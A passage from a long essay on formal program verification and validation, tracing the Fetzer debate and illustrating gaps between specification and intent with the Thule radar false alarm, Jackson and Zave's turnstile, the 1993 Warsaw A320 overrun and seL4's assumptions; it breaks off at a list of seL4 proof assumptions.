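Fetzer also cited Cohn, praising her forthcoming paper *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* for its sensitivity to the issues he had raised. He had to add that Cohn disagreed with him, since she and her Cambridge colleagues Lawrence Paulson and Michael Gordon had written one of the letters against his article. Dobson and Randell also cited her study of VIPER. Ladkin took the study as a reminder that a proof about one part of a computation is only part of the case for depending on a system.

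Paulson now considers Cohn's paper the better critique of extravagant claims about verification. She avoided the philosophy and concentrated on misleading statements that exaggerated what people had verified. If a seller calls a chip verified and the proof stops at some intermediate description, a buyer can ask which descriptions the proof connected and what it left out. The seller can then correct the advertisement or extend the proof to the next level down. Fetzer's complaint has no such remedy. Somebody has to test chips to find out whether the factory made them according to the lowest description and whether they will wear out, because no extension of the proof can show this.

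The ten had also pointed out an error in what Fetzer wrote about low-level software. He had written that assembly-language programs, whose instructions correspond closely to those of the machine, do not lend themselves to verification. He conceded that the sentence "may be literally false", and said he had meant that they were no easier to verify than other programs. He then turned to his avionics example, in which a cruise missile rewrites its own programs on the way to the target, and invited the ten to go along and verify them in flight. This is a real difficulty, but it has little to do with the gap between logic and machines. The rewritten programs are hard to verify because their text does not exist until the missile is in flight, and an abstract algorithm that nobody has written yet would be just as hard to verify.

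### What follows for practice

Fetzer's third claim, that people had much to lose by pursuing guarantees, caused the most offence. The ten took him to mean that verification was useless and possibly harmful. They replied that the same reasoning would apply to every attempt to learn about programs by studying their text, including most of theoretical computer science. Ladkin remembers the article as arguing that the American government should stop funding verification.

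Fetzer denied that he had called verification useless. He wrote that people should not pursue it "in the false belief that it can" guarantee the performance of any program. He also insisted that he had always allowed for verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and in his 1990 message to Martin he gave three references, the first to two pages of the original article. His position therefore differs very little from that of Barwise or McCarthy, who also called it a branch of applied mathematics.

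The next day Fetzer set out his views as a series of theses in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990). He rejected the thesis that formal proofs can conclusively guarantee a program's performance, but accepted that they provide "relative, inconclusive evidence". He had no doubt that they should be one of several methods of assessing software, but denied that they should be the only one or even the main one. He thought verification always required deductive reasoning, but not always a formal proof. Martin replied that he could find effectively nothing to disagree with. A few days earlier, two of the ten, Mark Ardis and David Gries, had faced Fetzer at an ACM conference. According to Fetzer, they too had disowned the thesis that formal verification should be the principal method.

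Ralph Johnson, of the University of Illinois, was less satisfied. He rejected both theses about guarantees because nothing, and certainly not testing, gives an absolute guarantee of a program's performance. "Inconclusive" therefore sounded worse than it was, since a proof still allows somebody to draw the useful conclusion that a program has no "dumb coding errors".

Fetzer argued that testing becomes more important as the consequences of a mistake become more serious, and that "We cannot know without testing the system". But by the standard he applied to proofs, people cannot know after testing it either. Paulson gives the best short answer to this practical side of Fetzer's case. A motorist who drives a car round the block can predict fairly well how it will manage a steep hill, but Paulson says that a program is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves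 blew underneath it. A proof about the design would catch this fault, which a test drive would almost certainly miss. But a test drive may reveal that this particular car has a loose wheel.

Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument is valid only against people who want to abandon testing completely, and he gives the developers of the verified kernel seL4 as an example of verifiers who still test. Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4, told him that they test code that has no proof, either because the proof assumes it is correct or because it belongs to a configuration that nobody has verified. They also measure speed and timing, and try the kernel with the libraries people use with it. Finally, they test the verified code itself, to confirm that the operations it offers to other programs are the ones people intended. This last kind of test is meant to find errors in the specification, which Fetzer's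 argument barely addresses.

### Beyond the machine

McCarthy and Barwise thought the hardware was the easier part of the problem. McCarthy considered a program that does some of the work of an airport control tower. It receives requests to land, detects whether the runway is clear and whether planes are too close together, and tells pilots to land, slow down or follow a particular aircraft. He gave it two specifications, named after a distinction in the philosophy of language between ordering somebody to do something and getting him to do it.

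The illocutionary specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs. For example, it may require the program to clear a plane to land only after receiving a signal that the previous plane has left the runway. People can prove that the program meets this specification from the program's text and the rules of the programming language. The perlocutionary specification is that the planes land safely. Meeting it also depends on whether the sensors and radios work, whether pilots obey, and whether some plane is in the area without using the system. McCarthy thought that even this could be a mathematical question, but only within a mathematical theory of pilots and planes. Such a theory might allow somebody to prove that a program meeting the first specification will also meet the second. As with the gates, the result would be only as reliable as the theory's description of the world.

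Barwise made a similar distinction between program correctness and what he called computer system correctness. Proving program correctness means proving that the program carries out a given algorithm. Computer system correctness requires the system to do the intended job where people will use it, which calls for a model of the surroundings and of the user, including what she believes about the program, what she is likely to want and whether she can handle a mouse accurately. He wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system was "a piece of cake" by comparison. He thought that many of the bugs in programs in general use came from situations or uses that nobody had anticipated, rather than from program errors.

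A Usenet exchange about a medical accident shows the difference between this kind of failure and the kind that concerned Fetzer. Johnson had heard that a radiation machine had killed patients because an operator typed too large a number. He wrote that he would have made the one routine that turned on the power do nothing unless the requested power was below a fixed limit. After testing the low-level code, he would know that the program could never set a fatal power level. A patient might still be hurt if the part of the computer that compares numbers broke, but this was much less likely than a slip by the operator.

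Nancy Leveson, who had been an expert witness in two lawsuits over the machine, the Therac-25, replied that the story was wrong. The machine had released the correct amount of radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced it before it reached the patient. The cause was bad programming, not the operator's typing. Johnson's check would therefore have passed, and someone could have proved that the check would always keep the power below the limit.

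A broken comparison circuit is an example of Fetzer's gap between the text of a program and the machine that runs it. It could defeat Johnson's check even if the limit on power were exactly the right rule. The missing filter is an example of the gap between intent and specification, because a rule about power alone doesn't require the filter to be in place, even on a machine whose circuits never break.

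## Specifications as models of the world

Ralph Johnson's check on power relied on the assumption that the radiation machine's filter was in place. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that all programs depend on such assumptions and that correctness proofs do not test them. Smith, who worked at Xerox and Stanford, wrote the paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war.

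### The moon and the early-warning radar

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back to earth, which the system's designers had not foreseen.

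Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith saw no reason to think a proof would have prevented the false alarm.

People who design a program first form a model of the problem, a simplified picture of some part of the world. Designers of traffic lights, for example, may use a model in which every vehicle contains enough metal to trigger a detector under the road and can cross the junction within a certain time. But bicycles often contain too little metal, and Smith once saw a tractor only halfway across when the lights turned green for the other road.

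Smith drew the computer, the model and the world side by side. The specification and the program both use the terms of the model, so a proof that they agree relates the computer to the model but not to the world. If the designers left the moon out of the model, both texts will omit it and can still agree. Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. He wanted computer scientists to call their result "relative consistency", and thought calling it correctness was "somewhere between misleading and immoral". Fetzer's gap between program text and physical machine is a separate problem, and Smith considered the hardware by far the easiest part to get right.

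A simulation does not test the model either, because programmers build the simulation from it. If the model omits the moon, so does the simulation, and no number of simulated attacks will produce this false alarm. Smith thought that only use in the real world could show whether a model was good enough. He hoped that the missile defence the United States was then planning, with an estimated ten million lines of code, would never be tested that way.

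In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) agreed that a correctness proof does not guarantee that a program will do what people intend, and said that almost everyone in the field accepted this. But he denied that every system rests on a model in Smith's sense. An aircraft model in a wind tunnel is a separate object that resembles the aircraft in some ways and differs from it in others, whereas the statement that a bowl holds five oranges leaves out a great deal but is simply true of the bowl. Ladkin also borrowed an argument from Berkeley's criticism of Locke. If people knew the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model resembled it. Anyone who can judge a model must therefore have some other access to the world, and may be able to describe the world directly in the specification.

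Ladkin is right that leaving something out is not in itself an error. The system at Thule went wrong because it treated certain echoes as coming from missiles, and the moon's echoes were an exception. A description that merely omitted the moon would have been harmless. The designers needed to know which general statements about the world their system relied on, and people can write such statements down and examine them individually.

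### Assumptions, specification and requirement

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, showed how to do this. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave distinguished three kinds of statement, for which later writers often use the letters R, W and S:

- R is the requirement, the effect that people want in the world.
- W is the set of domain assumptions, which describe how the environment behaves regardless of what the machine does.
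- S is the specification, which describes how the machine must behave where it meets the environment.

Together, the assumptions and the specification must imply the requirement:

```
W ∧ S ⇒ R
```

The course slides *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) call this condition the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. A program proof instead establishes that the program satisfies S. To conclude that R will hold, people need both results, and W must be true.

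S may mention only events that the machine can detect, and may constrain only events that the machine controls. The requirement for a missile-warning system is about attacks, but its specification has to be about signals on wires, so W has to connect the two. Smith had warned that designers might prove that a system will raise the voltage on a line by three volts, when people wanted it to launch a missile only if an attack is real.

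Jackson wrote in *The meaning of requirements* (1997) that a specification should give the programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Dijkstra had argued in 1989 that a formal specification could and should separate software from the world it deals with. Jackson disagreed in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, writing that the developers of a radiotherapy system have to consider how staff position and restrain patients, and what the radiologists do. An individual programmer on the project can ignore these things only if somebody else has put them into W.

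Jackson and Zave's own example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. A visitor pushes the barrier part of the way, and it then turns by itself and lets her in. A small computer counts coins and pushes, and can lock or unlock the barrier. It has no sensor for people entering. The zoo's first requirement is that nobody should enter without paying. In a slightly simplified form, the statements are these:

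- R: the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins.
- W1: pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push.
- W2: nobody can push the barrier while it is locked.
- S: the computer keeps the barrier locked unless there have been more coins than pushes.

The proof is short. By S and W2, a push can happen only when coins outnumber pushes, so the number of pushes never exceeds the number of coins. By W1, the number of entries never exceeds the number of pushes. It therefore never exceeds the number of coins, which is R. (After the last paid push the computer needs a moment to lock the barrier. The proof works only if the barrier takes longer than that to come round, and this is one more assumption for W.)

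Now suppose the lock is worn, and a hard shove moves the barrier even when it is locked. A visitor gets in without paying. The computer has counted correctly and sent every signal that S requires, and the proof contains no mistake, but R fails because W2 is false.

The formula alone does not rule out bad assumptions. If W includes R, then W and S imply R whatever S is. This also holds if two assumptions in W contradict each other, just as every program is correct if no input satisfies its precondition.

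### Three different faults

The worn lock is only one way in which a program that satisfies its specification can let the zoo down.

S can be too weak. The specification above defines when the barrier must be locked but never requires the computer to unlock it. A turnstile that stays locked forever satisfies S and keeps entries from exceeding coins, but it breaks the zoo's second requirement, that anyone who has paid should be allowed in. To fix this, S must also require the computer to unlock the barrier whenever coins outnumber pushes.

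R can also fail to match the intent. Jackson and Zave pointed out that no machine could meet the second requirement if taken strictly, because a police cordon might keep a paying visitor out. They therefore required only that the machine not prevent another entry while coins outnumber entries. They also let visitors put in several coins at once, so that teachers could pay for groups of children. Suppose a teacher puts in twenty coins for twenty pupils, and a stranger slips through ahead of the last child. The barrier locks because entries now equal coins. Both requirements, as stated, still hold, even though a child whose entry was paid for is left outside.

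If S is too weak, an attempt to prove that W and S imply R will fail. But a false assumption in W or a misstated requirement in R doesn't prevent a proof. To find those errors, someone has to use validation methods to compare W with the environment and R with what people want.

The distinction also shows who should correct the fault. Ladkin suggested something similar for hardware. If P is what the system must do, the verifier can prove the weaker statement "either the hardware has failed or P". If P then turns out false, the hardware must have failed, so a hardware engineer should fix it, not the programmers. He thought there was no such device for requirements. Smith explained why requirements are troublesome by imagining a chain of requests. The people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. Several steps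 later, a technician has to write a program that distinguishes two volts from four. Smith asked whose intent counts if correctness means doing what somebody intended.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Jackson made the accident a standard example of a false W. His simplified version concerns reverse thrust, in which the engines direct their exhaust forwards to slow the aircraft. Pilots should be able to use it on the runway but never in the air.

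- R: reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- W1: the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- W2: the wheel sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn.
- S: reverse thrust is available exactly when the sensors send pulses.

Given W1 and W2, the pulses arrive exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, so S implies R. But on a wet runway a tyre can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without turning. The sensors then send no pulses, so reverse thrust stays off, as S requires, even though the aircraft is moving along the runway.

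The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994; transcribed by Ladkin for the University of Bielefeld, 1996) describes a false assumption of this kind about a different signal. The aircraft had three means of slowing down, each with its own condition. In the table, struts are the shock absorbers of the left and right main landing gear, and ground spoilers are panels that destroy the lift of the wings.

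| Device | Condition for its use |
|---|---|
| Thrust reversers | Both struts compressed |
| Ground spoilers | Both struts compressed, or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots |
| Wheel brakes, in their normal mode | Wheels on both sides turning faster than 80 per cent of a speed that the brake computer works out |

Reverse thrust depended on the weight on the struts, not on wheel rotation. The crew had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind and came in fast, at 159 knots at a height of 50 feet, when the usual speed for the aircraft's weight was 130. They also had a tailwind. They banked right against a crosswind, and the right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left strut did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. By then the pilots had been holding the reverser levers at full for five seconds, and they could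 not override the lock. The spoilers and reversers then began to work, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds after the left strut registered contact. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

Each strut needed a load of 6,300 kilograms to compress, and the aircraft weighed about 58,900. The struts could not both be compressed while the wings carried more than about 46,300 kilograms, nearly four-fifths of the weight. The spoilers would have put more weight on the wheels by destroying the lift, but they could not deploy until both struts were compressed or the wheels on both sides were turning fast enough.

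The flight recorder's figures give a rough idea of how much the delay mattered. After the left strut compressed, the aircraft slowed by about 1.9 metres per second every second. If it had slowed at that rate from first contact, it would have needed about 2,000 of the 2,030 metres available to stop.

The wet runway in Jackson's account did matter, but mainly in a different way. The investigators found that aquaplaning made the braking less effective, especially near the end of the runway, where locked wheels slid on a cushion of water and steam. Aquaplaning may also have delayed the wheel brakes, which did depend on wheel rotation. The report contradicts itself about this delay. According to one passage, the 72-knot condition does not apply to the wheel brakes, but other passages use that condition to explain why the brakes started four seconds late.

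Jackson's argument still holds after the correction if W is changed to "both struts are compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the runway". That assumption combines two claims. The first is that an aircraft with both struts compressed is on the runway. This claim, which must hold to keep the reversers from opening in flight, remained true at Warsaw. The second is that an aircraft on the runway has both struts compressed, and this was false for nine seconds. The designers had chosen a signal that was more likely to keep the reversers shut on the ground than to let them open in the air. If they had accepted a single compressed strut, the Warsaw pilots could have used reverse thrust sooner, but other pilots could have used it after only brushing the runway with one wheel.

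Someone could also place the fault in R. If "on the runway" means that both struts are carrying weight, W is true by definition, and R held throughout the landing. But then R no longer expresses the intent, because people also want to stop an aircraft that is rolling on one main wheel and its nose wheel. Which of the three faults applies can therefore depend on how someone defines the terms.

None of this depends on whether anyone had proved the braking software correct. The investigators found that the aircraft was serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers came on when the struts met the conditions for activating them. They criticised the crew for misjudging the landing and not taking off again to retry it.

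### How much of W people can write down and test

Much of W can be formal. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* rewrites the crew manual's description of braking in a notation that translates into logic. According to the manual, the ground spoilers extend when the main landing gear touches down. But a computer has only the signals from its sensors, so Ladkin advised analysts to use two variables for each such condition, one for the condition itself and one, marked "sensed", for the system's record of it. He found eight variables in the description that stood for conditions outside the system, and reduced them to six because the other two could be derived from those. W then has to state when the real condition and the sensed one agree, since they can differ, as they did for nine seconds after touchdown at Warsaw.

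Jackson and Zave wanted every such statement to be refutable by observation. If somebody at the zoo sees two pushes with no entry between them, W1 is wrong. Engineers can likewise put a strut under a press and measure the load that compresses it. It is harder to test whether both struts will compress soon after touchdown, because this depends on speed, wind, bank and the pilots. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots when they expected sudden changes of wind, while Airbus's manual allowed 15. An engineer who relied on the Airbus manual would have underestimated the speeds Lufthansa permitted.

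Smith thought that people could not specify much about human behaviour. Ladkin replied that a specification can be conditional, stating how the system will behave if the operators follow their own specification. He was right that such a statement is as rigorous as any other, but somebody still has to find out whether the operators will follow theirs. In another false alarm that Smith described, an operator mounted a training tape of a full-scale Soviet attack on the wrong computer. That computer then happened to take over from one that had broken down, and for a while people mistook the simulated attack for a real one. The assumption that the data come from the radars is easy to write down, and a test with the right tape would have confirmed it.

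The formal statements also depend on ordinary language for their meaning. Before writing any logic, Jackson and Zave explained in plain English how to recognise each event. An entry, for example, happens when a visitor pushes the barrier fully home and so gains entry to the zoo. By this definition, a boy who climbs over the barrier has not entered, so R remains true even though he is inside the zoo.

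No one can be sure that W is complete, either. Smith imagined ordering a refrigerator from a supplier who will deliver anything that fits the contract. The buyer specifies the temperature, power and price, but does not think to forbid the refrigerator from throwing things across the room when somebody opens the door. The contract may also be too strict, since a refrigerator will not stay cold with a toaster running inside it.

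Defenders of verification can reply that a proof at least makes people write their assumptions down. Smith conceded much of this, writing that trying to prove a program correct typically forces people to set out their model explicitly and completely, and that the attempt often uncovers mistakes that the finished proof would not identify. Suppose someone wants to prove that a warning system raises the alarm only if there is an attack, and the system is specified to raise it when certain echoes arrive. To complete the proof, they must state the assumption that only missiles produce such echoes. Testers can use the same system for months without stating this assumption, and if the moon never rises in front of the radar during that time, their results will give them no reason to question it.

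The reply is sound as far as it goes, though neither Smith nor Ladkin counted how often such attempts uncover a false assumption. Writing the assumption down would not have revealed that the moon was a counterexample, so Smith was right that someone might have completed a proof without thinking of it. But an astronomer could have disputed the written assumption without reading the program. This opportunity arises only if the requirement refers to attacks. If it referred to echoes and voltages instead, people could prove that the system met it without writing down what else might cause an echo.

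## Verification and validation

Verification means checking whether one description of a system agrees with another, usually a program with its specification. Validation means checking whether a specification, or the finished product, is what people need. For example, an astronomer who disputed a missile warning system's assumption that only missiles produce certain echoes would be helping to validate the system.

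Formal verification uses proof to check that software meets its specification, but engineers use the word "verification" more broadly. Easterbrook (2010), in *The difference between verification and validation*, also includes testing, inspection and design analysis. He had drafted his definitions in the 1990s for a NASA facility that checked software. He wrote that verifying software should require no subjective judgement if the documents are precise enough, but that validation is "an extremely subjective process".

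### Boehm's two questions

Barry Boehm, of the aerospace company TRW, put the difference into two questions that textbooks still repeat:

- Verification: "Am I building the product right?"
- Validation: "Am I building the right product?"

GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the questions to Boehm's 1984 work. He published *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* that year, but the questions may be older, since he gave a conference paper with almost the same title, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*, in 1979.

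Boehm's survey *Software Engineering* (1979) describes a project that shows why both questions matter. The programmers worked down skillfully from the top of an order-processing system to its details, but they had not spent enough effort deciding what belonged at the top. The finished system was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating to use than the cumbersome manual system it replaced.

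Boehm thought that engineers who accept an arbitrary specification and write a correct program for it have done only part of their job. They must also help develop a suitable specification and make sure the result is useful. He wrote that they need some psychology and economics as well as computer science to do this.

### Whether the dispute produced the distinction

A common story is that the distinction between verification and validation came out of the dispute over program proofs. In this account, verifiers responded to criticism by claiming only that a program agrees with its specification, and they called everything else validation. Maurer's 1979 letter seems to support the story, because in it he admitted that he had once held the view under attack.

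When Maurer distinguished program correctness from specification correctness, he was quoting his own paper from a San Francisco conference in February 1977. An editors' note printed with the letters in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* says that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis first submitted their article to *Communications* that April. They had presented an early version in January. Maurer could have heard of it, but authors usually write conference papers months ahead, so he was probably not replying to it.

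Military projects had used at least one of the words much earlier. Boehm quotes advice that W. A. Hosier published in 1961, based on two American air-defence projects, one of which was the early-warning system that mistook the moon for missiles. Hosier told contractors that as soon as a program's specification was definite, they should start thinking about how to verify that the program met it. He also warned that nobody could show that a program met a specification such as "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it."

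By February 1978 "verification" and "validation" were both in use, but people did not agree on what they meant. *Issues and Perspectives in the Validation of Tactical Software* (Goss, 1978), a report for the US Navy, called the terminology "chaotic". Goss wrote that verification had once meant looking for errors in a simulated environment, and validation had meant looking for them in a real one. He introduced the word "authentication" for proving a program correct, used "validation" for testing it, and let "verification" cover both. Zelkowitz's *Perspectives on Software Engineering*, published the same year, listed validation, verification and program correctness as separate keywords.

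Goss had also seen the gap between intent and specification. According to him, recent military reports attributed most software failures to information lost in translation, such as requirements that failed to communicate the problem and specifications based on poor requirements. He called coding errors "only a relatively minor annoyance". A proof might therefore confirm that the code was correct without addressing the main cause of failure. Goss gave no counts, but *Software Requirements*, by Bell and Thayer at TRW, had analysed data on two very different types of requirements and found that problems in the requirements were important and surprisingly similar across projects.

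These documents show that the idea and both words were in circulation before the 1979 article, but not who first used "validation" for checking a specification against people's needs. Goss's older sense is close to this one, because a trial in the real environment may reveal that the specification was wrong, but someone could also run such a trial only to look for coding errors.

The dispute influenced how Boehm described verification. In his 1979 survey he cited De Millo and colleagues, along with Gerhart and Yelowitz's collection of errors in published proofs, and concluded that people should expect "considerably less than a full guarantee" from a program proof. He took the critics to mean that formal methods would never suit projects with unstable requirements and a high tolerance for faults. Boehm thought formal methods were already worth using for software that controls the release of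 nuclear weapons, and that they would come to suit more kinds of software. But stable requirements were uncommon. At one IBM laboratory, the requirements of an average project changed by 25 per cent during development.

### Dijkstra's two problems

In 1988 Dijkstra made a similar distinction in an essay on teaching computer science. He wrote that a specification separates two problems. The correctness problem is how to build a machine that meets the specification, and the pleasantness problem is whether we would like to have such a machine.

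Dijkstra and Boehm made nearly the same division for different purposes. Dijkstra wanted the specification to keep the two problems apart so that people could treat correctness as mathematics, while Boehm wanted the same engineers to take responsibility for both. Jackson's radiotherapy example, in which developers have to think about the patients, supports Boehm. It also shows that "pleasantness" is a poor name for the other problem, because getting it wrong can harm patients.

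Dijkstra's separation helps someone writing a proof. A person proving that a program never switches on a beam above a fixed limit doesn't need to know anything about patients. But work on the correctness problem often raises questions about the specification, such as what the line-breaking program should do with a word longer than a line. If the person writing the proof treats such questions as somebody else's problem, nobody may ever ask the people who will use the program.

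### What the standards mean

Official definitions and textbooks disagree about what validation means. The 2004 edition of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for verification and validation defined it as checking whether software satisfied its intended use. The Capability Maturity Model, which grades how organisations develop software, required only that the software satisfy "specified requirements". The course notes *A Framework for Test and Analysis* print the Capability Maturity Model's definition alongside Boehm's questions, although the two can give different answers about the same software.

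| Source | Verification checks whether | Validation checks whether |
|---|---|---|
| Goss, his own usage | a program is sound, by proof or by testing | a program passes a set of tests |
| Boehm | people are building the product right | people are building the right product |
| Capability Maturity Model, in *A Framework for Test and Analysis* | the products of a phase meet the conditions set at its start | the software satisfies specified requirements |
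| IEEE (2004) | the products of an activity conform to its requirements | the software satisfies its intended use |
| Pezze and Young | descriptions at neighbouring levels of detail agree with each other and with the code | the system serves its intended purpose |
| Kuehl and Hawker | the finished system satisfies its requirements | the requirements express the problem correctly |

If a customer's only written requirement is that the output be in ascending order, the sorting program that always returns (0,0,0) passes validation under the Capability Maturity Model's definition. It fails under the IEEE's definition, because nobody can use it to sort anything. An organisation that follows the first definition can truthfully report that it has verified and validated the program without asking the customer whether the output must contain the same numbers as the input.

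In his talk to systems engineers, *Validation: Losing its Differentiation*, Armstrong (2011) explained validation as asking whether people had tested the right things, but one of the definitions he collected was compliance with an original requirement. If that requirement is itself a written document, validation under this definition is another comparison of the product with a text.

The definitions also differ over what people should validate. Kuehl and Hawker apply the term "validation" to the requirements, before anyone designs the system. Pezze and Young apply it mainly to the overall specification and the final code. A chart from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, has separate validation steps for the requirements, the design and the finished system.

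Validating a specification lets people correct it before anybody has written the program, but they have to imagine the product from a description. They can try out a finished product, but by then changes may be expensive or come too late. Boehm observed that once an organisation starts using a system, however unsuitable, people find ways to work around its faults and are then reluctant to give up those workarounds. In some hospitals, the first version of an information system was so far from what the doctors would accept that the developers had to scrap it.

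Easterbrook criticised textbooks that confine validation to the start and end of a project. He wrote that requirements change throughout, partly because new software makes new things possible. Boehm's *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* likewise includes the principle "perform continuous validation".

Easterbrook explained the distinction between verification and validation, but advised people who do this work to forget it and treat the two as a box of tools for asking different questions about software. They should learn when each tool is useful. Boehm reported a trial that supports using several. William Howden tried eight methods of testing and analysis on programs that contained 28 errors. The best method, which tested different paths through each program, found 18, and checking against the requirements in the specification found seven.

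### Three ways to validate a specification

Suppose a library wants a program to manage loans, and it has one copy of each book. The specification has three rules:

1. A reader may borrow a book only if she has fewer than five books out.
2. When a reserved book comes back, the library holds it for the reader who reserved it first.
3. Only that reader may borrow a book the library is holding for her.

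Each rule looks sensible on its own. But suppose Ann has five books out, which is her limit, when a sixth that she has reserved comes back. The library holds the book for her, so nobody else can borrow it, but she can't borrow it either. The book stays on the shelf until Ann returns something or the library changes the rules.

Running the specification is one way to find this out. A programmer turns the rules into a rough working model, and the librarian uses it to work through an ordinary morning at the desk. If Ann's case comes up, with a reader at her limit and a reserved book waiting for her, the librarian will see that the model does not let anybody borrow the book. Otherwise, the model will seem to work perfectly.

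Another way is to derive consequences that the librarian can judge. Rules 1 and 3 together imply that if a book is on hold for a reader with five books out, nobody can borrow it. This theorem holds for every reader and every book, and the librarian can decide whether she likes it without knowing any logic. But somebody has to think of deriving it, and the rules have endless other consequences, most of them uninteresting.

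The librarian can also give examples of what the program should and shouldn't allow. She might say that a book should never sit on the shelf when somebody wants it and nobody may borrow it. An analyst then looks for a counterexample, a situation that the rules permit but the librarian has ruled out. Lowering the limit from five books to one makes the search much smaller, because a counterexample then needs only two readers and two books. For example, Ann has one book out and the other is on hold for her. She can't borrow it because she has reached her limit, and Ben, who wants it, can't borrow it because of the hold. A program can try every case this small, including those that nobody thought of.

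None of these methods proves that the specification matches what the library wants. Running the specification and searching through cases both leave other cases untried. A derivation covers every case but shows only what the rules imply. As Kuehl and Hawker put it in their slides, people "cannot prove only refute correctness through observation".

Whether Ann's case counts as a refutation depends on the librarian. She may decide that it is a mistake, or she may like it because it gives Ann a reason to bring a book back. Ben will probably disagree. Kuehl and Hawker list disagreement among the people affected as one of the difficulties of validation, and running the model again cannot settle it.

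### Models of open systems

An assumption about the world, part of W in Jackson and Zave's scheme, has to agree with the facts. Nobody can change how radar echoes behave by decree, as the librarian can change her library's rules. In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in the journal *Science* that people can neither verify nor validate computer models of natural systems. They used "verification" to mean establishing that a model is true.

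They argued that natural systems are open, meaning that nobody knows everything that affects them. A model's predictions may match observations even when the model is wrong, because its errors can cancel out.

For example, suppose a model of an underground reservoir assumes that wells take out 30 million cubic metres of water a year and rain puts back 10 million, so it predicts a loss of 20 million. In fact the wells take out 40 million and rain puts back 20 million, so the loss is also 20 million. Measurements of the water level will agree with the model for years. If a drought then halves the water that rain puts back, the model will predict a loss of 25 million cubic metres, but the reservoir will lose 30 million.

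This argument fails as an objection to verifying software, because "verification" has a different meaning there. Somebody could prove that the reservoir program solves the model's equations to a stated accuracy without proving anything about the reservoir.

Validation is harder to defend. The objection is right if validating a model means showing that it is true, since years of agreement did not show that the reservoir model was true. But under the IEEE's definition, validation means showing that software is suitable for an intended use, which is a more modest claim. Anyone who calls a model validated therefore has to say for what use. The water company can use its model to plan for years with ordinary rainfall, even though the model is wrong about the wells, but it cannot safely use the same evidence to plan for a drought.

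The company can also check the assumptions separately. Meters on the wells would show that they take out 40 million cubic metres, not the assumed 30 million, an error that did not show up in the water-level measurements. This is a good reason to write down W as individual statements that people can test, as Jackson and Zave recommended. Such tests still give no certainty, because there may be wells that the company doesn't know about.

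Climate models raise a further difficulty because they have no detailed specification. Easterbrook wrote that they could not have one, since scientists build them by repeated refinement. He therefore thought that definitions of verification and validation that depend on a specification made little sense for them. But climate laboratories already used many techniques for checking their models, and he dismissed critics who called the models insufficiently checked without knowing those techniques. Nobody can prove such a program correct without a specification, but people can still look for errors in it and compare its results with the climate.

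### What the distinction leaves unsolved

Distinguishing verification from validation does not solve the problem of getting from intent to specification. Suppose the librarian decides that no book should wait more than a week for a reader who has reached her limit. An analyst can state this requirement formally, change the rules, and verify by proof that they now meet it. Somebody still has to ask whether a week is the right length of time, and whether it includes days when the library is closed. Whenever people turn part of their intent into a formal statement, they can verify the rules against it, but they have to validate the statement itself informally.

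*Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a textbook chapter on safety standards, states that what software is "intended to do" is an informal notion and must remain partly so. Engineers put as much of this intent as they can into the functional requirements, which describe how devices running the software should behave.

Having separate names for verification and validation still has some practical value. It gives customers a reason to ask sellers of verified software who checked the specification, how, and whom they consulted. It also helps a project assign each task to people who can do it, since the person best at proving theorems about library loans may never have worked in a library. These benefits disappear if the project defines validation as agreement with a written requirement, because the seller can then answer the customer satisfactorily even if nobody consulted the library's users.

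One reader of Easterbrook's blog, Mohan, doubted that engineers should validate products. When the personal computer was new, he wrote, many experts thought it foolish to have a computer at home, and a strict assessment might have killed the idea. He argued that people's needs vary and that companies often cannot tell what customers will want until they have something to sell. He thought validation belonged to marketing departments.

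Easterbrook agreed that developers of many consumer products can leave validation to the market, or release the software in small steps and see what people like. But he considered validation crucial for safety-critical software. He said the root cause of most software-related accidents was a failure to validate, where the software did the wrong thing in a situation its developers should have anticipated. He gave no figures. Still, the makers of a radiation machine cannot leave validation to the market, because patients may be injured before anyone learns that the specification was wrong.

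## Where verified systems have failed

Nobody had proved the early-warning system at Thule correct, so its false alarm shows only what a proof might have missed. Software that people verified and others then tried to break is better evidence. A fair amount of it now exists, despite the 1979 prediction that no verifier would ever prove a real system correct.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

The best-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the program that controls the hardware and keeps programs out of each other's memory. Its 200,000 lines of proof, for fewer than 10,000 lines of C, show that the code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows. Among other things, this rules out buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Trustworthy Systems, the group that did the work, warns in *The Proof* that proofs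 establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take for granted. The main items are:

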